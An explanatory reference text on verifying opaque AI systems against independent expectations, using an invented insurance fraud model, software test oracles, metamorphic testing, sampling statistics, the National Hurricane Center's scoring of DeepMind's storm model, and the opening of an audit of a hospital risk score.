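# Checking the outputs of opaque AI systems against independent expectations

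## Why opaque outputs are hard to check, and what an independent expectation is

An AI model is opaque, or a black box, when the person checking it cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because the owner withholds the internals or because they are too complex to interpret. Most AI models now in use are opaque to most of the people who depend on them. One way to check such a model without examining its internals is to compare its output or result with an expectation, which is a statement, made separately from the model, of what the right output or result would be. People have used this method to check hurricane forecasts, hospital risk scores, police licence plate readers, AI-written software and AI-found proofs, and it has worked better in some of those fields than in others.

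The example here is an invented insurer that receives 100,000 claims a year. A model reads the forms, photographs and repair invoices in each claim file and flags the claims that look fraudulent. Staff investigate the flagged claims, and the insurer pays the rest. The model has flagged a claim for a water-damaged kitchen. The insurer wants to know whether this flag is right and whether the model is good enough to keep.

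### Opacity and scale

Suppose a human claims handler had refused the kitchen claim and written that the repair invoice was dated two days before the leak. A colleague could check the invoice and overturn the refusal if the handler had misread the date. The model's flag comes from a very long chain of arithmetic on numbers that don't correspond to anything a colleague could look up, and a wrong flag looks the same as a right one. A language model can print a reason next to the flag, but that reason is another output of the same model, and somebody has to check it too.

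*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) counts this opacity among the main technical barriers to auditing AI. It also distinguishes explainability from auditability. A system is explainable if humans can understand how it reaches its decisions, and auditable if outsiders can evaluate it against standards set in advance, whether or not anyone can explain it. For example, a person who knows nothing about a bathroom scale's circuits can audit it with a five-kilogram weight, as long as they can put the weight on the scale and read the dial. The equivalent for AI models is black-box access, which is permission to send inputs and see outputs. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) treats this access as the minimum for an audit, but how much more an outside auditor needs is in dispute.

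Scale is a separate problem, and it would remain even if the model were perfectly transparent. If an investigator needs twenty minutes to check one claim carefully, checking all 100,000 would take more than 33,000 hours, or about twenty people working full time for a year. An insurer that employed those people would have little use for the model. So the insurer checks a sample and has to infer from it how the model behaves on the other claims.

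Opacity and scale need different remedies. To deal with opacity, the insurer needs an outside source for the right answer. To deal with scale, it needs either a source that is practical for a computer to consult for every claim, or a sample large enough to support the conclusion it wants to draw.

### The test oracle problem

Software testers faced the first of these needs decades before AI models were common. A test consists of an input and a way of deciding whether the resulting output is right. Testers call the second part an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The survey found that researchers had made great progress in generating test inputs automatically but much less in automatically deciding whether the outputs were correct, so people still had to judge the outputs of the many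 tests a computer could generate.

Often no practical oracle exists. Elaine Weyuker made this point in the early 1980s, and *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) starts from it. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains that this is because, for many systems, the only way to find out whether an output is right is to redo the system's work.

Some outputs are easier to check than others. Chen and colleagues compare two programs. The first solves a set of simultaneous equations, and a tester can easily check its answer by putting the numbers back into the equations. The second finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. The tester can confirm that every step of the proposed route exists, but would have to search the network again to confirm that no shorter route exists. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proposed running small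 checking programs alongside a large one, and required them to be faster than the program they check. For some tasks, a checker that fast can prove that an output is wrong but can't confirm that it is right.

The kitchen claim resembles the shortest route. Nothing in the file balances when the flag is right.

AI systems are harder to check because many of their tasks have no single right output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness for AI agents as covering a range of answers, since the same request can produce different acceptable replies on different runs, and what counts as acceptable can depend on who is asking. If the insurer's model also writes letters to claimants, hundreds of different letters would be acceptable. Comparing each one with a single approved text will reject nearly all of them, but a check loose enough to accept every good letter will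 also accept some bad ones.

The oracle itself can be wrong in two ways, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the miss and the false alarm. In a miss, the tester believes the program passed when it did something wrong, and in a false alarm, the tester believes it failed when it behaved properly. Barr and colleagues express the same idea by describing a perfect oracle as both sound, meaning it accepts only what is right, and complete, meaning it accepts everything that is right. In general, no real oracle has both properties.

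Scoring programs for AI benchmarks show how easily these checks can go wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tests one such program. The benchmark has an AI agent carry out tasks on a database. The scorer then compares the final state of the database with the state a reference solution would have left, and searches the agent's last message for certain strings. The database comparison works in any language, but the text search can fail an agent that does the job and reports it in other words or another language.

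### Where an expectation can come from

The insurer has several possible sources for a right answer about the kitchen, and they fail in different ways.

The most direct check is a recorded outcome. For example, an investigator visits, finds the kitchen dry, and the claimant admits that the leak never happened. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. But outcomes arrive late, and for most claims they never arrive, because the insurer pays without sending an investigator. The insurer often has only a proxy on file, a quantity that is easy to record and stands in for the one that matters. One such proxy for fraud is whether the claimant withdrew after a letter from the fraud team, but honest people who dread a dispute also withdraw.

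A written specification can also settle some cases. The policy covers burst pipes and excludes slow seepage, so a reviewer can compare the model's decision with the clause. But specifications leave more open than their writers think. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had AI models write tests from specifications of just ten requirements each. In 91% of runs, the models reported at least one question that the specification left unanswered.

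When a requirement is precise enough, someone can write it as a formal rule and have a program check every record against it. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give the example of a finance system that must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. The insurer could require that no refusal letter goes out before a named person has signed the decision, and check all 100,000 files in minutes. Alamdari and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always hold, what must eventually happen and what must hold until something else does. If a rule requires something to happen eventually but sets no deadline, the checker needs a third verdict, "not yet settled". For example, an invoice that is still unpaid today has neither satisfied nor broken the rule "Every valid invoice must eventually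 be paid".

Applying a formal rule also requires recognising the events it mentions. A log records the date of a signature but not whether an agent greeted the customer warmly, which is another example from Alamdari and colleagues. They therefore use a language model to label the events and a conventional program to check the order of those events. Small models used only as labellers matched or beat much larger ones that judged the whole log on their own. Proof checking, in which a program confirms every step of a mathematical argument, is the strictest use of formal rules.

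An independent expectation can also come from expert judgement. Two senior investigators read the kitchen file without seeing the flag and write down what they think. Barr and colleagues call the human the final source of oracle information when no automatic source is available. Experts are expensive, and they disagree. The insurer can measure the disagreement by giving both investigators the same 200 files. If they differ on 30 of them, a model that differs from one investigator on 30 files has not necessarily made 30 mistakes.

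A second system can take the expert's place. Weyuker used the term pseudo-oracle for a separately written program that takes the same input, so that a tester can compare the two outputs and look into any difference. The insurer might buy a fraud model from another company and have investigators check the cases where the two models disagree. This finds only the errors that the two systems do not share. In an experiment that Sion and April cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write versions of the same program, and the versions tended to fail on the same inputs.

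The quality of the second system also matters. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) asked two language models for the expected outputs of programming tasks and compared their answers with those of a panel of programs that a benchmark had already accepted as correct. It used only inputs on which the whole panel agreed, which should have made matching easy. On one set of tasks, the weaker model matched the panel 44% of the time and the stronger 59%. On a separate set, with the method fixed beforehand, the figures were 28% and 50%. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, and a leading model should do far better. Still, an expectation that is wrong half the time produces mostly noise, and nobody can tell it from a good one without comparing it with something else.

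### Metamorphic testing: checking outputs against each other

When no source can supply the right answer, a tester may still know how the right answers to several inputs must relate to each other. Chen and colleagues named checking outputs against such a relationship metamorphic testing, because the tester makes new test cases out of old ones.

Suppose a program computes sines to a hundred digits. Nobody knows offhand what the hundredth digit of sin 1.234 should be. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so a tester can check the program without knowing the correct value, by running it on both 1.234 and π − 1.234 and comparing the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program is wrong.

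The same method works for the shortest-route program. In a network where every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*. And if the program's route passes through some point *v*, the shortest distances from *x* to *v* and from *v* to *y* must add up to the shortest distance from *x* to *y*. Chen and colleagues wrote a faulty route-finder and tried it on a small network, where both relations exposed the fault. On a large network, its answer would be hard to check by eye.

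In general form, a metamorphic relation is an implication:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the inputs satisfy the relation R_in, then the outputs of the program f must satisfy the relation R_out. If the inputs satisfy R_in but the outputs don't satisfy R_out, the program has a fault. Passing the test proves much less, since a program that always returned twice the sine would pass the test above every time.

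For the claims model, the insurer could change the claimant's name or shuffle the photographs, and neither should change the flag. It could also add an obviously forged invoice to an honest file, which should not lower the suspicion score. The insurer can run these tests on every claim it has without knowing which are fraudulent. However, a model that flags every claim for a water-damaged kitchen would also pass them, even though it doesn't separate the fraudulent kitchen claims from the honest ones.

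The relations themselves become unreliable with ordinary language. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier papers, put 36 of them into a testing tool and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. On average, 18% of the tests violated a relation. In one case, GPT-4 was asked whether one sentence followed from another and answered "neutral", but after a paraphrase that should have changed nothing, it answered that the sentence did follow. Cho and colleagues then read 937 violations by hand and judged that only about 60% were real faults. An automatic rewording can change the meaning of a sentence, in which case the answers should differ.

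The 18% figure is not a reliable guide to current models, because the three models tested are now old. The false alarms should concern users of the method more, because a relation's performance depended on the relation and the task, and very little on the model. Some relations detected many failures with few false alarms, and metamorphic tests caught 11% of failures that ordinary testing with labelled answers had missed. The insurer should therefore try each relation on a few hundred files and read the violations before relying on any count of them.

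### What makes an expectation independent

An expectation is independent when nobody used the model's output to set it and nobody who gains from a good result controlled it. Its independence depends on who set it, when they set it, and whether the model's output can leak into the evidence.

Suppose the company that sold the insurer its model earns a bonus if investigators confirm 90% of the flags. The company also wrote the definition of "confirm", which counts a withdrawn claim as confirmed. Diakopoulos describes an audit as a systematic comparison of a system with claims, expectations or standards. He notes that the expectations can come from regulators, standards bodies, ethical principles or other social norms, and that conflicts of interest can spoil the result. If the team that built the product does the checking, he prefers to call it an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise rather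 than an audit.

Sion and April apply the idea to software that AI agents write, drawing on an engineering standard for critical systems. They ask for three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the verifier has not seen the builder's reasoning or tests, and it may run on a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's own process cannot start, configure or stop the verifier. Independence of incentive means that the verifier is not rewarded when the software passes, since that reward would give it the same incentive as the builder.

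It is easy to justify an output after seeing it. An investigator who is shown a flagged file and asked whether the flag was reasonable will find something odd in it, because most files contain something odd. What counts as fraud should therefore be written down before anyone sees which claims the model flagged. In Sion and April's scheme, the verifier writes its first tests from the specification alone, and those tests are frozen before it reads any of the code.

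Leakage from the model into the evidence is the hardest of these faults to see. The insurer in the example already has this problem, because its investigators look only at flagged claims. When the model misses a fraud, the insurer pays the claim and records it as honest. At the end of the year, the model has flagged every fraud the insurer knows about, but this would be true however many it missed. To fix this, the insurer has to send investigators a random selection of unflagged claims mixed in with the flagged ones, without telling them which is which.

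Sion and April tested how much independence helps in practice. They had an AI model build three small software services and write tests for them. They then ran those tests on versions of the services that each contained a deliberately inserted fault, 46 faults in all. The builder's own tests caught 85% of the faults on average. A second copy of the same model started from a fresh conversation and wrote its first tests from the specification before reading the code. Its tests caught 95%. A model from a different company followed the same steps, and its tests caught 85%, no better than the builder's.

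The benefit therefore came from starting without the builder's conversation. The builder's programs were correct, but its tests omitted some details that it had handled properly, and a model that had not seen the conversation tested some of those. The experiment compared only one pair of models, and the outside one may have been the weaker tester, so a different supplier might still help in other cases. The evidence for starting fresh is also weaker than the averages suggest, because the two sets of tests performed the same on 34 of the 46 faults, and there was no difference on one of the three services.

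Even an independent and correct expectation can produce meaningless results if the comparison is faulty. That experiment also had a defect in the program that ran the tests, which could not handle tests of a certain form and recorded them as failures. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had first counted as invalid. They noticed it after the runs, although one AI builder had already reported that the tests it was failing had been called without their arguments.

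### How many outputs someone has to check

If the insurer has a good source of expectations and finds that every decision in a random sample is right, it can conclude that the model's errors are probably rare, but not that the model never errs. A simple formula gives how rare the errors are likely to be.

If the model gets a share *p* of all decisions wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is

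*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications, and recommended it for samples of more than 30. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations has shown only that the complication rate is below about 3%.

If the insurer checks 300 decisions and finds no failures, that supports a claim that the failure rate is under 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need to check about 30,000 decisions and find no failures. At twenty minutes per decision, this would take 10,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for six people.

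Even 30,000 checks are enough only if all of them come out right. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the rate the standard allows, would pass all 30,000 only about 22% of the time. One failure raises the number of checks needed to about 47,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to safety tests, in which testers send a model harmful requests and count the harmful replies. AdvBench is a public set of 520 such requests, so a perfect score is still consistent with a harm rate of nearly 0.6%. Kaur also calculates how much a perfect score should change someone's opinion. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean replies cut the odds on the higher rate about fourteenfold, which is strong evidence. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. Safety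 tests of ordinary size can thus settle questions about common failures, but Kaur finds them too small by orders of magnitude to settle questions about rare ones.

All this assumes that the checked outputs are a random sample of the outputs that matter. The insurer breaks that assumption if it checks the first claims to arrive, the short files, or the claims a supervisor picked out. Thirty thousand error-free decisions on small windscreen claims are good evidence about windscreen claims, but not about other kinds. A safety test has the same weakness, because real users will write requests that differ from those in the test. The formula also treats 500 rewordings of one request as 500 independent trials, which they are not. And fraudsters do not submit claims at random. If one finds a form of invoice that the model always accepts, an error that occurred once in 50,000 claims last year can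 occur a thousand times this year, even if the model has not changed.

Averages also hide failures that occur only on a few unusual inputs. If the model wrongly flags every claim on a policy written before 1990, and 40 such claims come in each year, the overall failure rate from this cause is 1 in 2,500. A random sample of 3,000 claims would miss all 40 about 30% of the time, and when it did include one, the single error would be easy to mistake for a random one.

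Language models' failures do cluster in this way, at least on arithmetic. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, took school mathematics problems, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and filled in the blanks to generate about 100,000 versions of each. On a problem about a juggler's golf balls, about 82% of one model's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. Another model went wrong when a recipe included exactly one cup of water, apparently because that triggered a needless conversion from cups to teaspoons.

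If failures are known to cluster, a checker can look for the clusters. Kim and colleagues had a program learn which inputs tended to cause failures, draw more of those, and then give each failure less weight to correct for the oversampling. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. The method requires a known right answer for every input, which is available for arithmetic but not for fraud, and the three models tested were small. It also has to find some failures before it can learn from them, and the team left out problems on which a model failed too rarely. The insurer can use the simpler part of the idea by drawing a separate sample from each group of claims it has reason to worry about. Forty checks on pre-1990 policies would have exposed the fault in two days.

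Kaur's calculations support the same conclusion. The strength of the evidence from a test depends on how differently a good model and a bad one would behave under it. If a bad model would fail a test nine times in ten and a good model one time in ten, a single clean trial provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary requests aimed at a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. A test that good and bad models fail equally often provides no evidence, however many failures it produces.

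### Counting right and wrong flags

So far we have treated each decision as either right or wrong. A model that flags cases can make two kinds of error, and they harm different parties. A missed fraud costs the insurer money, while a false flag puts an honest person under investigation. Suppose the insurer investigated every claim for one year and learned the truth about all 100,000.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
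|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the problem, here 2,000 of 100,000 claims, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the check flags, here 1,600 of 2,000 frauds, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound cases that the check does not flag, here 93,100 of 98,000 honest claims, or 95%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 1,600 of 6,500, or about 25%.

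So a model that catches four frauds in five and clears nineteen honest claimants in twenty is wrong about three times out of four when it flags a claim. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so the one in twenty that the model wrongly flags outnumber the frauds it catches. If the insurer knows only that the kitchen claim was flagged, the claim is probably honest.

Precision depends on the base rate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a base rate of 10% would give a precision of 64%, and a base rate of 0.2% would give about 3%. A seller who tests the model on a file in which half the cases are fraud can truthfully report a precision of 94%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is no better a guide. In this example the model's accuracy is 94.7%, lower than the 98% that a model would score if it never flagged anything.

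The insurer can measure precision from the flagged claims alone, which it investigates anyway. Measuring sensitivity also requires knowing how many frauds were missed, and the 400 missed frauds are among 93,500 claims that nobody examined. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims would contain about four of them, which is enough to show that missed frauds exist but far too few to tell with any confidence whether there are 150 or 900.

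The same measures apply to an investigator who reviews the model's decisions. The rule of three assumes that the investigator's sensitivity is perfect. If the investigator notices only 80% of the model's errors, the bound after *n* clean checks rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*), and showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 37,500 checks.

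## Hurricane forecasts: an opaque model scored against the storms

The insurer in the example never learns the truth about most of its claims. Hurricane forecasters have an outcome metric as good as any in this reference, because they find out where each storm went within days of predicting its path. An outcome metric measures what happened after the system gave its output.

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. It began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The most successful of them comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind's model learned from past weather, whereas traditional physics-based models solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Google DeepMind's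 *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's account of a paper it published in *Nature* that August, describes training on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms.

James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns "in very subtle ways that a person could not extract". Nobody can yet fully explain how Google DeepMind's model achieves its accuracy, and the company calls this an open research question. The model uses data on a grid of 28-kilometre squares, although specialists had thought that good forecasts of a storm's strength needed a much finer grid. The company has published the code and weights, but someone can inspect every number in the model and still not learn why it forecast that a particular storm would head towards Florida.

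### How the NHC scores a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position of the storm's centre and its maximum sustained wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. At the end of the season, staff compare these forecasts with the "best track". The NHC's *Forecast Verification* defines the best track as a reconstruction of the storm's position and strength at six-hour intervals, which NHC analysts make afterwards from all the available data.

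Track error is the distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast position and the best-track position. If a forecast for Thursday noon put the storm's centre at 25.0° north, and the best track puts it at 25.5° north at the same longitude, they are half a degree of latitude apart. A degree of latitude is 60 nautical miles (111 kilometres), so the track error is 30 nautical miles. Intensity error is the absolute difference, in knots, between the forecast wind speed and the best-track wind speed.

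The next step is to average the errors. A model that was unavailable during the hardest storm of the year would have a misleadingly low average, so the NHC compares models only on the same set of forecasts. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025 or the first five in the eastern Pacific. The comparison therefore leaves out those storms for every model.

A large physics-based model that starts from noon data may finish after the NHC has issued its noon forecast. To be fair to the forecasters, the NHC scores the latest run they could have used, adjusted to match the storm's current position and strength.

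Some storms are also easier to predict than others. To allow for this, the NHC runs a simple baseline model called CLIPER5, which uses the storm's recent motion and the usual behaviour of past storms but no information about the current atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast improves on the baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − model error) / baseline error

A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, a forecast no better than the baseline has 0%, and a worse one has negative skill.

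Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the NHC's results for 2025. In the Atlantic they compared 135 forecasts for 48 hours ahead. The average track error was 191.0 nautical miles for the baseline, 41.4 for DeepMind's model and 49.2 for the official forecast. The skill scores are therefore:

- DeepMind's model: 100 × (191.0 − 41.4) / 191.0 = 78.3%
- Official forecast: 100 × (191.0 − 49.2) / 191.0 = 74.2%

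Forecast skill can improve even when raw error rises. In 2025 the NHC's average 48-hour intensity error in the Atlantic was 13.7 knots, up from 10.0 over the previous five years and above a government target of 10 knots. But the error of the intensity baseline, a similar simple model, rose from 16.5 to 23.1 knots, because an unusually large share of that year's storms strengthened very quickly. The NHC's skill therefore rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%.

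The baseline is only a rough guide to forecast difficulty, especially at long range. Cangialosi and colleagues cite an unpublished NHC study of 1990–2009, in which baseline errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours but 23% at 120 hours. They also warn that the baseline is less useful for judging a single storm.

### Results for track

The table gives the average errors that Cangialosi and colleagues reported for 2025. In each pair, the first number is for DeepMind's model and the second for the official forecast.

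| Hours ahead | 24 | 48 | 72 | 96 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track (nautical miles) | 26.4 / 31.1 | 41.4 / 49.2 | 66.5 / 81.4 | 111.7 / 113.9 | 173.1 / 168.5 |
| Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | 27.5 / 27.3 | 38.7 / 41.1 | 45.3 / 52.6 | 56.7 / 77.8 | 87.3 / 111.9 |
| Atlantic intensity (knots) | 9.4 / 9.3 | 12.3 / 13.1 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 17.3 / 17.2 | 21.9 / 20.4 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity (knots) | 8.6 / 7.9 | 11.5 / 10.3 | 12.9 / 10.5 | 15.9 / 14.5 | 16.7 / 14.2 |

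In the Atlantic, the model's track error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at three days, but it had no advantage by day five. In the eastern Pacific, the model had no advantage on the first day, but its error was 27% smaller at four days.

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. But for track forecasts in 2025, this was false at most lead times, according to the NHC's own figures.

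The *Nature* paper's main result is that the model gave an extra day of warning. Google DeepMind found that its three-day forecasts for storms from 2023 and 2024 were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The NHC's 2025 figures support this as a comparison between models. DeepMind's three-day track error in the Atlantic was 66.5 nautical miles, close to the leading European physics-based model's two-day error of 65.2.

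The official forecast is harder to beat, because forecasters blend many models and correct them. Its Atlantic error reached 66.5 nautical miles at about 63 hours, if we interpolate between the published figures. By that estimate, DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storms about nine hours further ahead than the forecasters did with the same error. A similar calculation gives about fifteen hours in the eastern Pacific.

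The 2025 results are also stronger evidence than a test on old storms, which relies on the developers having kept those storms out of the training data and their design choices. In 2025 the model issued its forecasts before the storms had moved, so the outcomes could not have influenced its training or design.

The results for 2026 are preliminary, since the NHC did not finish its 2025 report until the following March. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported figures that Franklin compiled up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model had the smallest track error of any publicly available model in the comparison and beat the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. According to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created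 Equal* (2026), the model was still ahead of the official track forecast in mid-October.

### Results for intensity

DeepMind's model has no comparable advantage in forecasting intensity. In 2025 it roughly matched the official forecast in the Atlantic and did worse in the eastern Pacific at every lead time. In Franklin's 2026 figures it did about as well as the official forecast, but the best performer was HCCA, an NHC tool that blends several models and corrects for their recent biases.

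Even this is a large improvement on earlier AI models. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, 2024) applied the NHC's procedure to AI models' forecasts of 2023 storms. The AI models' track errors were comparable to those of the best models in use, but their intensity errors were larger than those of even the simplest baseline. They almost always weakened the storm, especially in the first day, a dangerous fault that a check of the tracks alone would have missed.

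The AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had the same fault in 2025. The centre has since trained a second AI system to predict and correct the first one's errors, as described in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. Local 10 reports that the correction cut the intensity error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. So far it applies only to the single-run version of the model, but forecasters rely more on the version that produces many scenarios. Scoring the forecasts against the storms was enough to find the fault and measure the improvement, without anyone explaining how the original model works.

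### Few storms, and fewer extreme ones

The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but they covered only 13 named storms. Errors in successive forecasts of the same storm tend to be correlated, so the forecasts are not independent trials. At five days, the Atlantic comparison included only 59 forecasts.

Averages from samples this small are unstable. According to National Hurricane Center records, the official five-day track error in the Atlantic averaged 126 nautical miles in 2022, 248 in 2023 and 115 in 2024. A few very bad forecasts can raise a year's average. Given such large swings, the gap of less than five nautical miles between the model and the official forecast at five days in 2025 is too small to be meaningful. The model's lead at two and three days is more convincing, because it appeared in both oceans.

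The 2026 season added little evidence about Atlantic hurricanes. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports ten named storms in the Atlantic, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) reports ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific, three of them in the strongest category.

Isaias was a striking success for DeepMind's model. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reported that conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. But Hogsett had warned earlier against judging a model by a single success or failure, and added that traditional models had done better on some storms.

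Forecasts of rapid intensification matter most and are even scarcer. The NHC defines rapid intensification as a rise of at least 30 knots in maximum wind within 24 hours. This happened 23 times in the Atlantic in 2025, which was an unusually high share of the forecasts but still only about 10%. A model could forecast these cases badly and still have a respectable average score.

DeepMind now generates 1,000 scenarios for each storm, partly to capture rare outcomes like these. The track and intensity errors in the table measure only the average of the model's scenarios, so they can't show whether its probabilities are right. If 100 of the 1,000 scenarios show a storm hitting a city and the storm misses, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong. A checker has to collect many forecasts of a 10% chance and see whether the event happened about 10% of the time, which requires far more storms than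 a season provides.

Chalumeau and Renard (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, scored the full range of scenarios that several AI models produced. DeepMind's FGN gave better probabilistic forecasts of location than the European physics-based system for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated. They also found that the leading AI models still had weaknesses in their intensity forecasts and in how widely their scenarios spread.

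### Who draws the best track

The NHC issues the official forecast and also draws the best track used to score it. Analysts smooth the track by judgement to remove brief wobbles, which can move a storm's recorded position by five to ten miles or more. A shift of that size matters for a 12-hour forecast, where the average error is 20 nautical miles, but very little for a five-day forecast, where the average error is above 160.

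Some evidence suggests that the choice of track makes little difference overall. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, first scores its forecasts against positions that warning centres issue during the storm. Its *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* says that using best tracks instead usually changes the seasonal averages only slightly.

The NHC reported that DeepMind's model had beaten the NHC's own forecasters, whom we might expect it to favour if it favoured anyone. But the NHC helped to develop the model, so this is less reassuring than it would be if the NHC had no stake in it. John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, listed first on the 2025 verification report, are also co-authors of the *Nature* paper, as are Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures, and Hogsett.

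This is a flaw under the strict definition of an independent expectation, but a fairly mild one, because the scoring rules are older than the model and nobody involved can influence the storms. Outsiders can also repeat the work. Chalumeau and Renard, who work at a French research institute and the insurer AXA, reached a similar conclusion about storm tracks.

### Forecasters who consult the model

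The official forecast partly depends on DeepMind's model, because forecasters look at the model's output before writing their own forecast. In 2026 the NHC also added the model to some of the blends that forecasters use. When forecasters rely on the model and it is accurate, the official error shrinks too, so the gap between the two errors understates how useful the model is. If the model is wrong and forecasters follow it, both forecasts miss by a similar distance and the comparison shows little difference between them.

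The skill score avoids this problem because its baseline uses no other model's output, so it is the better measure of how good DeepMind's model is. The gap between the model and the official forecast shows instead whether the forecasters would have done better by copying the model.

They might have had a smaller average error, but that only partly measures what emergency managers need, because they also need a forecast that stays steady between updates. Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs. Forecasters prefer gradual changes, since a county can't order an evacuation and cancel it every six hours, and the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had a substantially smaller track error than the official forecast. But its predictions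 shifted erratically at first, and Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

### Why outcome scoring is easy here

Scoring forecasts against outcomes works well for hurricanes because the outcome is known soon. A five-day forecast can be checked after five days, and a season produces hundreds of forecasts to learn from. An insurer, by contrast, might wait years for a court to decide whether a claim was fraudulent.

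The NHC also records an outcome for nearly every forecast, whether or not anyone acted on it, while the insurer has outcomes only for flagged claims. The hurricane record has one gap, because a forecast counts only if the storm was still a tropical cyclone at the time the forecast was for. If a model predicts a powerful hurricane for day five but the storm falls apart on day three, the day-five error is left out of the average.

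Finally, the forecast doesn't change the outcome it predicts. A hurricane follows the same path whether or not a warning leads a coastal town to evacuate. By contrast, a hospital that acts on a model's warning about a patient may prevent the illness the model predicted.

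## Hospital risk scores: choosing the right outcome to check

Everyone agrees on what it means for a forecast to miss a hurricane's position, but hospitals have no such agreed measure of who needs extra care, or even of who has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Anyone checking a medical risk score therefore has to choose something in the records to stand for the need or illness the score is meant to predict. Two American scores looked good or bad depending on that choice.

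### A score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems buy software that ranks patients by risk. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the largest without naming it. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum.

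The software reads a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, but not race. It produces a score for the following year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme for them.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained risk scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They also had the insurance claims used to compute each score, each patient's costs in the year the score was meant to predict, and health records for that year with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. They received no money from the manufacturer and had no contact with it until they had finished the analysis.

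Their method was to compare Black and White patients with equal scores. If a score *R* measures some outcome *Y* equally well for both groups, then

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

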